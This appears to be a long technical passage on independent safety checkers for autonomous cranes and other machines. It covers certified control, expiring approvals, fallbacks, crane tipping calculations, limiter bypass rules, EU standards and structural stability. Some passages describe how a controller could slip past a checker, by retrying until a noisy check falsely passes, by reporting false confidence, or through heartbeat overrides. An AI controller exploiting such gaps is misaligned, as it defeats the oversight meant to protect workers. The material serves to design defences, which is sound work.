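The designs so far all assume that the estimate of the surroundings is correct. Jackson and colleagues argue that this estimate is the weakest part of a self-driving car's system. They want a checker to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it catches the dangers that matter), and they argue that a checker that interprets its own sensor readings cannot be all three. For example, a simple checker that stops the car whenever 10% of its laser readings show something close would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer readings than that. Even with a threshold of 90%, it could stop the car for heavy snow on an empty road. Software that tells snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem, but it is too complex to prove correct.

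Under certified control, the controller does the difficult interpretation and submits evidence with each proposal. To continue straight ahead, it sends a selection of laser readings from which it has removed the snowflakes. Each reading is direct evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point where the light bounced back. The sensor adds a digital signature to its readings, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent any. The checker then tests three things:

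- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed size

If all three hold, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model car one-tenth of full size, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted the evidence when the way was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded readings from plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. Removing those readings left a gap, and the checker refused. The checker took 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand, and the controller's part took 2,162. This slightly overstates the difference, since all but 98 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries, but an assessor who wanted to trust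 the controller would have to trust the libraries too.

The checker cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin object, which on a building site could be a scaffold pole or a taut cable. Certified control also adds a new source of false refusals, because the checker refuses even a safe action if the controller fails to assemble its evidence. Bansal and colleagues regard these refusals as a loss of performance with no effect on safety. Jackson and colleagues concede that they become a problem when intervening is itself risky, which is the better view when a machine has a load in the air.

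### What the checker must not share

The two programs on the inspection robot shared a laser scanner, and certified control does not remove that weakness. Signed readings prevent the controller from altering the data, but they don't prevent errors from a dirty or badly aimed scanner. Jackson and colleagues suggest a variation in which the checker uses the evidence to determine where to look, then takes the reading with its own sensor. This keeps the checker simple, and it no longer has to rely on the same scanner as the controller.

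The checker also needs computing time that the controller cannot take away. Bansal and colleagues list three arrangements: separate computers, separate groups of processor cores on one computer, and a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several isolated ones. All three can protect the checker from a crash in the controller, but only separate computers can protect it from a failed circuit board. Even separate computers will both lose power if they share a fuse and it blows. The checker therefore needs its own power supply, or the machine must be built so that losing power triggers the fallback. For example, Kakizaki requires cranes to have a spring-closed brake, which needs power to stay open and so closes when power is lost.

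A design mistake can easily take away a safety layer's authority to stop the machine. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a common example. A vehicle's carefully built safety layer gives way to the autonomy software as long as it receives a heartbeat, a regular signal meant to show that the software is working. But the heartbeat may come from a timer on the autonomy computer, which keeps ticking after most of the software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results. An unsafe command can then override the safety layer.

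Designers also create such overrides on purpose, because a simple checker is usually more cautious than the controller and might refuse to let a vehicle into an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle itself. An override makes the controller's complex software as critical to safety as the checker, so that software would need the same proof. Koopman and colleagues say that designers must choose between a simple checker that refuses some safe actions and a more complex one that takes more work to verify. They also suggest assuming that the controller is malicious and knows every detail of the design, then working out whether it could cause harm. If it could, it is part of the safety system.

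*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if the controller can reach the motors directly on 1% of occasions, the chance of an unsafe movement is at least 1% of the rate at which the controller chooses unsafe actions, however good the checker is. The paper also rules out relaxing the check when the controller reports high confidence, because a faulty controller may report high confidence every time.

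### Permissions that expire

A correct approval can become wrong before the machine acts on it. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) give a factory example in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. A planning program decides to restart a stopped conveyor. The decision takes about a second, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed when it arrives, but the situation has changed, and someone's hands may be in the machine.

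In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often correct approvals become wrong after a delay. They used five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers, and tested the approved actions again eight control steps later. For a machine that acts four times a second, that is a delay of two seconds. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become wrong, depending on the system.

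Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

Suppose a crane may place beams only when the wind is below 10 metres per second. The wind is at 8 and has recently been changing by about 0.25 metres per second each second, so the approval lasts 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 seconds. If the wind had been changing by 1 metre per second each second, the approval would last 2 seconds. With this rule, the share of approvals that went wrong fell to between 0 and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from approving fewer actions, because the figures count only the actions that each method approved. The rule also assumes that conditions will change no faster in the next few seconds than they did recently, which is false in a sudden gust. None of the five systems was a physical machine, so the percentages are little evidence of how the rule would work on cranes.

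An expiry time does not help if the world changes one millisecond after the check. D'Agati and colleagues therefore attach a version number to the information a command depends on. The number goes up whenever the information changes, and the machine's low-level controller carries out the command only if the number still matches the one the sender saw. In their experiments on emulated and physical equipment, any check made on a copy of the machine's state missed pauses that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command went out. Only a check inside the low-level controller, in the same cycle that produced the movement, caught these pauses. The version number also caught a pause that someone had made and then cancelled, which a check of the current state alone would miss.

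When one number tracked changes across the whole plant, unrelated changes cancelled valid commands, in the worst case all of them. The crane's command to release the hook should therefore depend only on the few facts that make release safe, such as the bolts being in, the rope being slack and nobody standing under the beam. The last check should run in the unit that opens the hook. Even then, the number changes only when a sensor or a person reports something, so an unreported worker does not change it.

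The machine must also treat no reply from the checker as a refusal, which the inspection robot apparently does not do. If the machine needs a new permission for every movement, a crashed checker triggers the fallback instead of letting the machine move unchecked.

### Asking again until something passes

Many modern controllers generate dozens of candidate actions and submit another whenever the checker refuses one, but engineers usually analyse a checker one proposal at a time.

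Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing any given unsafe action, because its measurements are noisy. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the controller need not be trying to cheat, because varied and repeated attempts are enough. The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If every attempt meets the same error, such as one misplaced column on the map, retrying does not raise the risk. In the worst case the chances add up, so 20 attempts at 5% make a false pass certain. A reliability figure calculated for one proposal therefore does not apply to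 a controller that can retry freely. The problem affects any checker whose answer involves chance, including a learned model.

The checker can fix this by working out the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The set contains only actions that are safe in every situation the measurements cannot rule out. For the earlier column, 1.1 ± 0.3 metres away, the set contains speeds up to about 1.04 metres per second. The checker refuses anything faster, however many proposals the controller makes. Wan and colleagues proved that the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal then has a limit that holds for every possible controller, including a hostile one, and that no other kind of check can guarantee this.

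When a set is calculated by fixed rules, only the measurements introduce chance. The true position may still lie outside the estimated range, or the engineers' proof of the limits and the fallback may be wrong. The first risk is easy to underestimate. If a checker relies on 13 separate measurements, each with a 95% chance of being within its stated range, the chance that all 13 are within range is about 51%.

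The same work shows that a checker cannot distinguish between situations that produce identical sensor signals. Suppose the sensors receive exactly the same signals whether a platform is empty or a worker is lying on it behind a parapet. If the checker has at most a 1% chance of letting a beam pass over the platform when the worker is there, it also has at most a 1% chance of letting it pass when the platform is empty. Better software cannot change this, so the site needs another sensor or a route that avoids the platform.

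### When stopping is not safe

All these designs rely on a fallback, which Wan and colleagues treat as a separate mode that engineers must certify in advance. For a wheeled robot on level ground, standing still usually works. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so designers use a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary.

When a crane stops, its load keeps moving. The beam that swings on for 1.7 metres takes about nine seconds to complete a full swing. The crane can stop it with almost no swing by slowing down evenly over those nine seconds, but from 1.2 metres per second that takes about 5.4 metres of clear space. A fallback for a hanging load therefore has to begin much earlier than the braking distance suggests. If the checker waits until the last moment, the only option left is an abrupt stop that leaves the load swinging.

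Holding the load still also becomes less safe with time. Rising wind pushes harder on a long beam, and a crane that holds one for an hour while someone investigates a refusal may face worse conditions than those that caused the refusal. Lowering the beam is better if there is somewhere to put it. Kakizaki's plan depends on a nearest safe set-down point, which exists only if the site keeps such points clear along the whole route, so the checker should refuse any lift without them.

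An arch is harder still, because its two halves stand by pushing against each other, and until the last piece is in, each half needs props or cables to hold it up. Suppose the checker refuses a proposal while the crane is easing that last piece into the gap. If the piece has not yet touched either side, backing it out is probably safe. Once it has begun to carry some of the thrust, pulling it away or letting go of it could bring down both halves. Holding still may be right for a few minutes, but wind and changes in temperature keep moving the two halves. Because the safe response changes partway through a single step, engineers have to choose it for each stage beforehand, and the checker has to know which stage the work has reached. Hobbs and colleagues describe an interlock monitor for a related case, in which two robots are physically joined and a sudden escape by one could damage both.

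Two dangers can also arise together. Bringing an overweight load closer to the crane reduces the risk of tipping but may carry the load over workers. Some aircraft designs deal with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft avoids the ground even if that takes it into forbidden airspace. Others use a single program that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this approach costs more to build and test.

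Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes, but its designers ranked collision prevention third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, during a landing, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre and can switch the system off. To avoid needless interventions, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic pull-up would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Crane crews are likely to react the same way to a checker that keeps stopping safe lifts.

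### A protective function that trusted one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm an automatic intervention can do. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing has said that MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like the earlier 737, not to prevent a stall, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The House Transportation Committee (2020) said it was meant to deal with stability problems caused by larger engines in a new position. On either account, MCAS worked like a fallback rather than a checker, because it took over part of the aircraft when a reading crossed a limit and did not examine the pilots' commands.

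On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that the sensor was misaligned (Bellamy, 2019) and listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. Ethiopia's investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a wrong sensor reading, as the most probable cause, and recorded a dive of 33,000 feet per minute close to the ground (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US accident investigators, the NTSB, agreed that wrong readings had caused MCAS to push the nose down until the aircraft hit the ground. They objected that the final report left out their evidence that an object,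 most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

A misaligned sensor and a bird strike set off the same chain of events because one wrong reading was enough to start it and nothing in the design stopped it. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed relying on a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review, followed by the way MCAS reset itself and repeated the command, and by how far it could move the tail. Boeing had relied on the pilots to handle a malfunction and, following FAA guidance, had assumed they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and the Indonesian report concluded that the assumption was wrong when MCAS kept activating.

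The redesigned MCAS software compares readings from both of the aircraft's sensors to detect a failed one, according to the FAA findings in a Senate Commerce Committee document. The pilots also receive an alert when the sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong. If an aircraft can fly without the function, the solution is to leave it off, but a crane with a beam in the air must keep holding the load. If the crane's two load sensors disagree, the checker can allow only movements that would be safe whichever reading is correct, such as lowering the beam straight down if the ground below is clear.

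## What must a crane's checker calculate?

A crane's checker must first check that the crane can carry the load through the whole proposed movement without tipping over or breaking. Engineers have solved most of this problem for cranes with human operators, and mobile cranes already have a device that compares the load with a limit and stops dangerous motions. But the device assumes that the load hangs straight down, which is roughly true only when it moves slowly.

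### Why cranes tip over

A mobile crane usually lifts while standing on outriggers, which are legs that extend sideways from its chassis. If it tips, it turns about the line joining the two outrigger feet nearest the load, much as a seesaw turns about its pivot. Each weight has a turning effect, or moment, equal to the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from that line. The body and counterweight hold the crane down, while the boom and the load pull it over. Kaur, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping*, write the condition for staying upright in this form:

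body × distance inside the line ≥ boom × distance outside + load × distance outside + load × outward swing

A hypothetical crane has 40 tonnes of body and counterweight centred 5 metres inside the tipping line, a 7-tonne boom centred 8 metres outside it, and a 5.4-tonne load hanging still 21 metres outside it. The holding side comes to 40 × 5 = 200 tonne-metres and the overturning side to 7 × 8 + 5.4 × 21, or about 169 tonne-metres, so the crane has about 31 to spare. It is in static equilibrium, meaning all forces and turning effects balance and nothing moves.

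Crane makers measure reach from the axis on which the crane turns, and call it the radius. The load above might be at a radius of 25 metres. For each combination of boom length and radius, the maker sets a rated capacity, the largest load the crane may lift there, and publishes it in a table called a load chart. Tipping usually sets the limit at a large radius, but at a small radius some part of the crane may break before the crane tips, so the chart gives whichever limit is lower.

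Makers also set the allowed load below the load that would tip the crane. Crane Briefing's *EN 13000 and the rated capacity limiter* (2008) mentions charts outside the European Union that allow 75% or 85% of the tipping load. At 25 metres, the invented crane would tip with about 6.9 tonnes on the hook, so a chart entry of 5.9 tonnes leaves a reserve of about a tonne.

### What the rated capacity limiter does

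The rated capacity limiter applies the chart. It measures the load and the boom's angle and length, calculates the radius from the angle and length, looks up the rated capacity and overrides the controls if the load is too heavy. ISO's *Cranes — Limiting and indicating devices* (2014), the international standard for these devices on mobile cranes, requires the limiter to act between 100% and 110% of rated capacity. A warning to the operator must start between 90% and 97.5%.

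The limiter blocks hoisting, extending the boom and lowering the boom, because each would lift more weight or move it further out. The operator can still lower the load. If the crane's capacity is smaller in one direction than another, the limiter also cuts power to the turning motion, but only towards the weaker side.

ISO's list of blocked motions also includes raising the boom. Although this brings the load closer, it can also lift a load off the ground, so a crane blocked from hoisting a load that is too heavy could otherwise lift it with the boom. ISO allows an override key for raising the boom when the load is already in the air. A checker must make the same distinction, so it needs to know whether the load is still resting on something.

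ISO's tolerances for the displays are cautious. When the load is above 75% of rated capacity, the display must show between 100% and 110% of the true weight, and the radius display may overstate the radius by up to 10% but may not understate it. A checker that uses these displays can therefore refuse lifts that are within the limit. For example, it might read a 5.4-tonne load as 5.94 tonnes and refuse the lift when the limit is 5.9 tonnes.

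Choosing the wrong load chart is dangerous because the limiter can then approve an unsafe lift even though its arithmetic is correct. A crane has different charts for different counterweights, outrigger positions and numbers of rope lines to the hook, and someone has to tell the limiter which arrangement is in use. ISO notes that there is normally no automatic check that the selection matches the real crane. If the crew extends the outriggers halfway but selects the chart for full extension, the limiter will overestimate how much the crane can safely lift. A separate checker won't catch the error if it reads the same setting as the controller.

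CEN's *Cranes* (2013), a draft amendment from the European standards committee, added monitoring of the outriggers to address the risk of a wrong setting. According to Liebherr's *EN 13000* (2023), written by the crane maker's head of design, the 2014 amendment requires only a warning. The company had by then gone further by fitting some cranes with a monitor that can shut the crane down and a way to identify the counterweights.

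### A beam that passes at rest and fails in motion

In this invented example, a crane's load chart allows 5.9 tonnes at a radius of 25 metres and 5.3 tonnes at 27 metres. A beam and its rigging weigh 5.4 tonnes together. The controller proposes to turn the crane at 2.2 turns a minute with the boom tip at 25 metres. A checker that uses only this target radius allows the move because 5.4 tonnes is below the 5.9-tonne limit.

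A load moving in a circle needs an inward pull, however, and the rope can supply one only by leaning outward. For a steady turn, the equations that Kaur and colleagues use for the swing reduce to

θ = Rω² / (g − lω²)

Here θ is the lean of the rope in radians, R the radius of the boom tip, ω the turning speed in radians per second, l the length of the rope and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 2.2 turns a minute, ω is 0.23 and ω² is 0.053. With 15 metres of rope,

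θ = (25 × 0.053) / (9.81 − 15 × 0.053) ≈ 0.147 radians, or 8.4 degrees

That lean moves the beam outward by 15 × sin 8.4° = 2.2 metres, to a true radius of 27.2 metres. The rated capacity on the chart is less than 5.3 tonnes at that radius, so the checker must refuse the proposal. The table gives the result at other speeds, using linear interpolation for capacities between the two chart entries.

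| Turns a minute | Outward shift | True radius | Rated capacity | 5.4 t beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 25.0 m | 5.9 t | Allow |
| 1.1 | 0.5 m | 25.5 m | 5.7 t | Allow |
| 1.9 | 1.6 m | 26.6 m | 5.4 t | Allow, barely |
| 2.2 | 2.2 m | 27.2 m | Below 5.3 t | Refuse |

A stricter checker would round the radius up to the next chart entry, and so would refuse to turn this beam at 25 metres at any speed. The controller could instead raise the boom first. At 22.5 metres and the full 2.2 turns a minute, the true radius is about 24.5 metres, which passes. Once the beam has stopped swinging, the crane can lower the boom to reach 25 metres.

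The refused movement would probably not have tipped the hypothetical crane. The swing adds 5.4 × 2.2 = 12 tonne-metres to the overturning side, and the crane had 31 to spare. The checker should still refuse the movement, because the reserve is there for things the checker measures badly or not at all, such as gusts and soft ground.

An ordinary limiter would probably not stop the crane. It calculates the radius from the boom's angle and length, neither of which changes when the load swings out, so it would keep comparing the load with 5.9 tonnes. The leaning rope pulls about 1% harder, but that is too little to matter. Even a limiter that used the true radius might not act, since the beam is only about 2% over the limit and ISO allows up to 10%. ISO also specifies that engineers calibrate and test the limiter at the crane's lowest possible working speed, when the load hardly swings.

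The example treats the beam as a point on a weightless rope and the boom as rigid, although a real boom bends under load and so reaches further out. It also assumes firm, level ground and still air. The least realistic assumption is that the crane gathers speed so gently that the beam settles into its lean without swinging past it. The turning speed, which would move the boom tip at 5.8 metres per second, is also high, since Kaur and colleagues give 1.1 turns a minute as a typical maximum for a full-size crane.

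### Model cranes that tipped over

Kaur and colleagues studied what happens when the load swings. They built a model crane with a boom 0.91 metres long and calculated a load chart for it. For each combination of boom length and radius, they simulated a quarter turn with the heaviest load the chart allowed, at 50%, 75% and 100% of a top speed chosen to match a full-size crane turning at 1.1 turns a minute. In several positions where the simulated crane was stable at rest, it tipped over during the turn. Their chart listed the heaviest loads the model could hold at rest, without the safety margin that manufacturers leave, so the result does not show how often a crane with a normal chart would tip over.

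They also ran the physical model with a load of 0.5 kilograms, less than it could hold at rest. During one automated quarter turn, the swings grew until the crane fell over.

Their remedy, input shaping, breaks each change of speed into smaller steps, timed so that the swings they cause cancel out. The timing depends mainly on how long the load takes to swing back and forth, which follows from the rope length alone (about 7.8 seconds for 15 metres). In the simulations, shaping cut the time for a quarter turn by at least 38% compared with the fastest unshaped turn that did not tip the crane. In 42 trials with people at the controls, it reduced the average peak swing from 13.1 to 10.7 degrees and collisions from 0.80 to 0.14 per trial. The crane sometimes tipped without shaping but never with it. The researchers have not yet tested the method in wind, with a changing rope length or on a full-size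 crane.

Shaping would not make the 5.4-tonne proposal acceptable, because it cancels only the swing caused by changes of speed, not the lean caused by steady turning. By the formula above, the lean on the small model is only about 1.3 degrees at top speed, so most of the 10 to 13 degrees in the trials probably came from starts, stops and uneven steering. On a real crane, the checker has to calculate both the lean and the swing and add them.

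### Keeping within a limit during the movement

A single steady turn needs one calculation, but a crane that is speeding up, slowing down and lowering its load needs a limit that holds throughout. In *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025) combined two methods from the previous section: filters that plan ahead, and control barrier functions, which measure how much room a machine has left. They mounted a crane with a 2.4-metre boom on a motorised platform that moved 5 centimetres to each side once a second to imitate a ship at sea. The crane had to lower a plastic pipe 4 centimetres wide into a tube with a 5-centimetre opening, without hitting the deck or anything on it.

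The safety function is the height of the pipe's lower end above an imaginary surface. The surface is low over the tube and rises into a rim around it, so the pipe can descend only when it is lined up with the tube. The control program plans one second ahead and picks the commands that follow the intended path with the least swing while keeping the safety function above zero.

Measurement errors can make that calculation wrong, so the program adds a margin, which it recalculates as the crane moves:

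1. It generates a set of slightly different states around the estimated one, within assumed errors such as 2 degrees in the angle of the pipe and 4 centimetres in the length of the rope.
2. It simulates each of them until the next command is due, including the moments in between, because a load can cross a limit and return between two checks.
3. It uses the worst result to set the margin.

In both the simulation and the physical experiment, the pipe crossed the limit without the margin and stayed inside with it. The researchers also proved that the limit always holds if the margin covers every possible error. The proof applies only approximately to the program, because the program's margin covers just the errors in its sample and assumes the previous command instead of the one about to go out.

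Daş and colleagues limited the pipe's position and did not consider overturning. For the beam, the safety function could be the rated capacity at the true radius minus the load. This margin would be 0.5 tonnes with the beam at rest and would fall below zero in the 2.2-turn example. A filter would slow the crane as the margin approached zero. Daş and colleagues also put their safety limits in the program that plans the movement. For a separate check, engineers would have to put the same condition in a second program, preferably with its own measurement of the load's position.

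### Other checks for the beam job

A crane's checker must calculate whether anyone is too close to the load. Hong Kong's Construction Industry Council proposes a "3-3-3" rule for lifting: keep 3 metres away from the load, raise it 0.3 metres, then wait 3 seconds for it to steady. *Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (Chen, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a camera and laser scanner to detect people in a cylindrical danger zone around a prefabricated building module. The system misjudged positions by an average of 0.78 metres for people and 1.56 metres for modules. If both errors went the wrong way, someone measured at 3 metres from the load could be less than 0.7 metres from it. To keep people 3 metres away despite average errors, a checker using these measurements would need to require a measured distance of about 5.3 metres,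 and larger errors would need a wider margin. The system sounds an alarm and informs the operator, so a checker would still have to use its detections to refuse a lift.

The checker must calculate the effect of wind, because ISO states that rated capacities do not take high winds into account. A wind of 10 metres per second pushes a 5.4-tonne beam, 12 metres long, 0.6 metres deep and broadside to the wind, with a force of roughly 900 newtons, or 1.7% of the beam's weight. On 15 metres of rope, that moves the beam about 0.25 metres. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a wind of 15 metres per second moves it nearly 0.6 metres. A wall panel of the same weight with a larger face would move further.

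The checker must calculate whether the ground can support each outrigger. An outrigger that carries 40 tonnes on a mat 2 metres square presses on the soil with 10 tonnes per square metre, and this load changes as the boom turns. Liebherr has fitted some cranes with a monitor for these forces. It cannot measure the strength of the soil, so an engineer has to supply that figure. If one corner sinks and the crane tilts by one degree, a boom tip 30 metres up moves about half a metre sideways.

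Before the crane releases a beam, the checker must confirm that the partly built frame can carry it, which takes a separate structural calculation.

The checker has to combine these effects instead of testing them one at a time. In the example, the beam reaches its limit when it is about 1.7 metres too far out. Turning at 1.1 turns a minute can move the beam 0.5 metres, a wind of 15 metres per second 0.6 metres and a one-degree tilt 0.5 metres. Any one of these alone would pass the check easily. If all three push the beam outward together, they move it 1.6 metres, not counting the wind on the boom or any swing from starting and stopping.

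Devices that cranes already have, such as the hoist cut-off switch mentioned earlier and the ISO-required limiter that keeps at least three turns of rope on the drum, can handle simpler conditions.

### Who can bypass the limiter

Crews sometimes need to bypass a limiter, for example to assemble the crane, to test it with an overload, or to get out of a deadlock in which the limiter blocks the movement that would bring the load to safety. Mobile cranes in Europe used to have a key that switched off all the limiter's cut-outs, and an operator in a hurry could use it to lift too much.

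In May 2008, Crane Briefing described a plan by a European association of crane makers to replace the key with a set-up button. Crews could use the button to assemble the crane but not to override the limiter during lifting. In a deadlock, the button would raise the cut-off to 110% of the chart and slow the crane to 15% of its normal speed. An emergency bypass outside the cab would be available if the limiter failed. The makers offered this plan as an alternative to a revision of EN 13000, the European standard for mobile cranes. Users had strongly opposed the revision, especially in the United States.

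The standard changed in 2010, and cranes delivered new in Europe since 1 May of that year must have the override key outside the cab, according to KHL's *EN 13000:2010 amendment* (2010). A button inside releases some extra capacity at reduced speed, and a data logger records each use of the button or key that takes the load above rated capacity. Cranes sold outside Europe without the CE mark could keep the old arrangement.

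Manufacturers and owners at first objected that an operator without the key might be unable to save a crane in an emergency. Five years later, in KHL's *EN 13000 crane accident reduction* (2015), the representative of the makers' association said that nobody had reported an accident from exceeding the permitted capacity on a European crane delivered after May 2010, and that there had been no complaints about the new position of the switch. This evidence comes from the industry's own members and includes no count of lifts or comparison with older cranes. The same amendment also introduced the logger. The representative of the owners' association said that insurers now ask for its records after an accident and that companies choose their cranes more carefully, so the fear of leaving a record may have done as much to prevent accidents as the position of the key.

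On an autonomous crane, the controller must not be able to operate the button or the key, but a person could still authorise a way out of a deadlock. The low speed limit makes this safer because the outward lean depends on the square of the turning speed. At 15% of 1.1 turns a minute, the beam in the example would shift by about a centimetre instead of half a metre.

### Standards and the law

EN 12077-2:2024 is the European standard for limiting and indicating devices on cranes of all kinds. iTeh Standards' *Cranes safety* gives its publication date as 16 July 2024. It sets general requirements for devices that restrict a crane's operation or inform its operator, and leaves the details to the standard for each type of crane. It does not cover changes of configuration, after which a limiter or checker needs a different chart. EVS's *Cranes safety* (2024) lists no directive or regulation against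 it, which suggests that it may not bring the legal benefit of a harmonised standard. Liebherr explains that a maker who follows a standard listed in the EU's official journal may assume that the product meets the law.

The 2023 draft of EN 12077-2 refers to EN ISO 13849-1, which grades the reliability of safety functions in machine controls. Its five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e, are based on the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Level c means between one and three dangerous failures in a million hours. A thousand cranes each working 2,000 hours a year would have two to six such failures a year in total, and a failure would cause harm only if an overload occurred before someone noticed it. These rates cover only component failures. For programming errors, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead of a rate, so a level c rating does not replace the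 proofs and tests discussed earlier.

These levels have been slow to reach mobile cranes. In 2013 CEN reported that a working group had found level c to be the right requirement but one that could not be met with the components on the market, mainly because the system has to process so many signals at once. The amendment therefore kept an older standard, EN 954, which grades control systems by how they are built and how they behave after a fault. An autonomous crane's checker would process more signals than a limiter does, including wind, people and the position of the load.

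CEN's *Cranes* (2020), a later draft, switched to EN ISO 13849 and added monitoring of outrigger positions, but it did not replace EN 13000:2010. DIN's *Cranes* (2025) still lists that edition, with its 2014 amendment, as the one a new draft is meant to replace. Public comment on the new draft ran from 30 November 2025 to 29 January 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board (2025), and the draft needs a formal vote before it can become a standard.

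The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, 2026). Like the directive, it requires that faults and logical errors in control systems do not create hazards. It also requires safety software and data to be protected against corruption. For a crane, that data would include the stored load chart.

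In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the regulation's cybersecurity clauses because the supporting standards were not expected until late 2026. Industry associations also asked to postpone independent assessment of AI systems that perform safety functions until at least 24 months after the European Commission finishes its guidance. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed both delays. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, still gave 20 January 2027 as the regulation's starting date.

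Designers have a reason to keep the checker simple, because the independent assessment applies to safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A program that compares a load with a chart by fixed rules does not need the assessment, but a learned detector that decides whether a person is under the beam may need it, depending on whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

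The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for such detectors. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from the Act's direct technical requirements, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components without binding AI-specific rules for two years. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply, and that manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime. Both are right, but a voluntary standard is weaker protection than a binding requirement. A manufacturer that puts a crane with a learned person detector on the market in 2027 will have to show that the crane is safe, though no AI-specific legal test will set how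 well the detector must find people.

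## How is each building step checked for collapse?

A crane can carry a beam safely into place and still make the frame collapse when it sets the beam down. The design drawings do not show whether the half-built frame can hold the beam, because they describe only the finished frame.

The order of work can decide whether a structure stands. Suppose a plank 2 metres long and weighing 200 newtons (about 20 kilograms) has to stick out 1.3 metres beyond the edge of a platform, with a 100-newton block on its inner end. The plank's centre is 0.3 metres beyond the edge, so its weight creates a tipping moment of 200 × 0.3 = 60 newton-metres. The block sits 0.7 metres inside the edge and creates an opposing moment of 100 × 0.7 = 70 newton-metres. The plank stays up once the block is in place, but it falls if a robot lays it first and lets go to fetch the block.

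### Testing the push as well as the plank

Now suppose the plank sticks out by only 0.8 metres. Its centre is 0.2 metres inside the edge, so its weight resists tipping with 200 × 0.2 = 40 newton-metres, and the plank needs no block. If a robot then presses down on the free end with 60 newtons to push a peg into a hole, it creates a tipping moment of 60 × 0.8 = 48 newton-metres, more than the 40 resisting it, and the plank tips.

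A checker that tested the structure only before and after this step would allow it, because the plank stands before the robot touches it and would stand afterwards with the peg in place. The checker must therefore also test the structure under the force of the action. The calculation is the same as for an overturning crane, and it can also be used to find safer alternatives. The robot could press with less than 50 newtons, or press closer to the edge, since 60 newtons at 0.5 metres adds only 30 newton-metres. It could also push up under the free end with a second arm. An upward push of 20 newtons would cut the tipping effect from 48 to 32 newton-metres.

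Cranes exert such forces too. A swinging beam can push a column sideways, and a rising hook that catches on a beam can pull the beam off its seat.

### Looking for forces that balance

The plank has one support, so one sum is enough. In a stack of blocks, each block may rest on several others, and it is not obvious how they share the weight. A program can treat the force at every contact as an unknown and search for values that meet these conditions:

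- the forces on each block add up to zero
- the turning effects on each block add up to zero
- two touching blocks act on each other with equal and opposite forces
- every force stays within the limits of its contact, so a dry joint can push but not pull, and friction cannot exceed a maximum

The program classifies the structure as stable if such forces exist and unstable if they don't. Without the robot's push, the platform can balance the plank by pushing up with 200 newtons at a point 20 centimetres inside the edge. With the push, the balancing force would have to be 260 newtons at a point 3 centimetres beyond the edge, where there is no platform.

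Toy bricks also grip each other, so a brick can hang from the one above it or hold down the end of a brick that sticks out. If a clip held the plank's inner end to the platform, it would have to pull down with 8 ÷ 1.2 = 6.7 newtons during the push, and the program would compare that force with the clip's strength.

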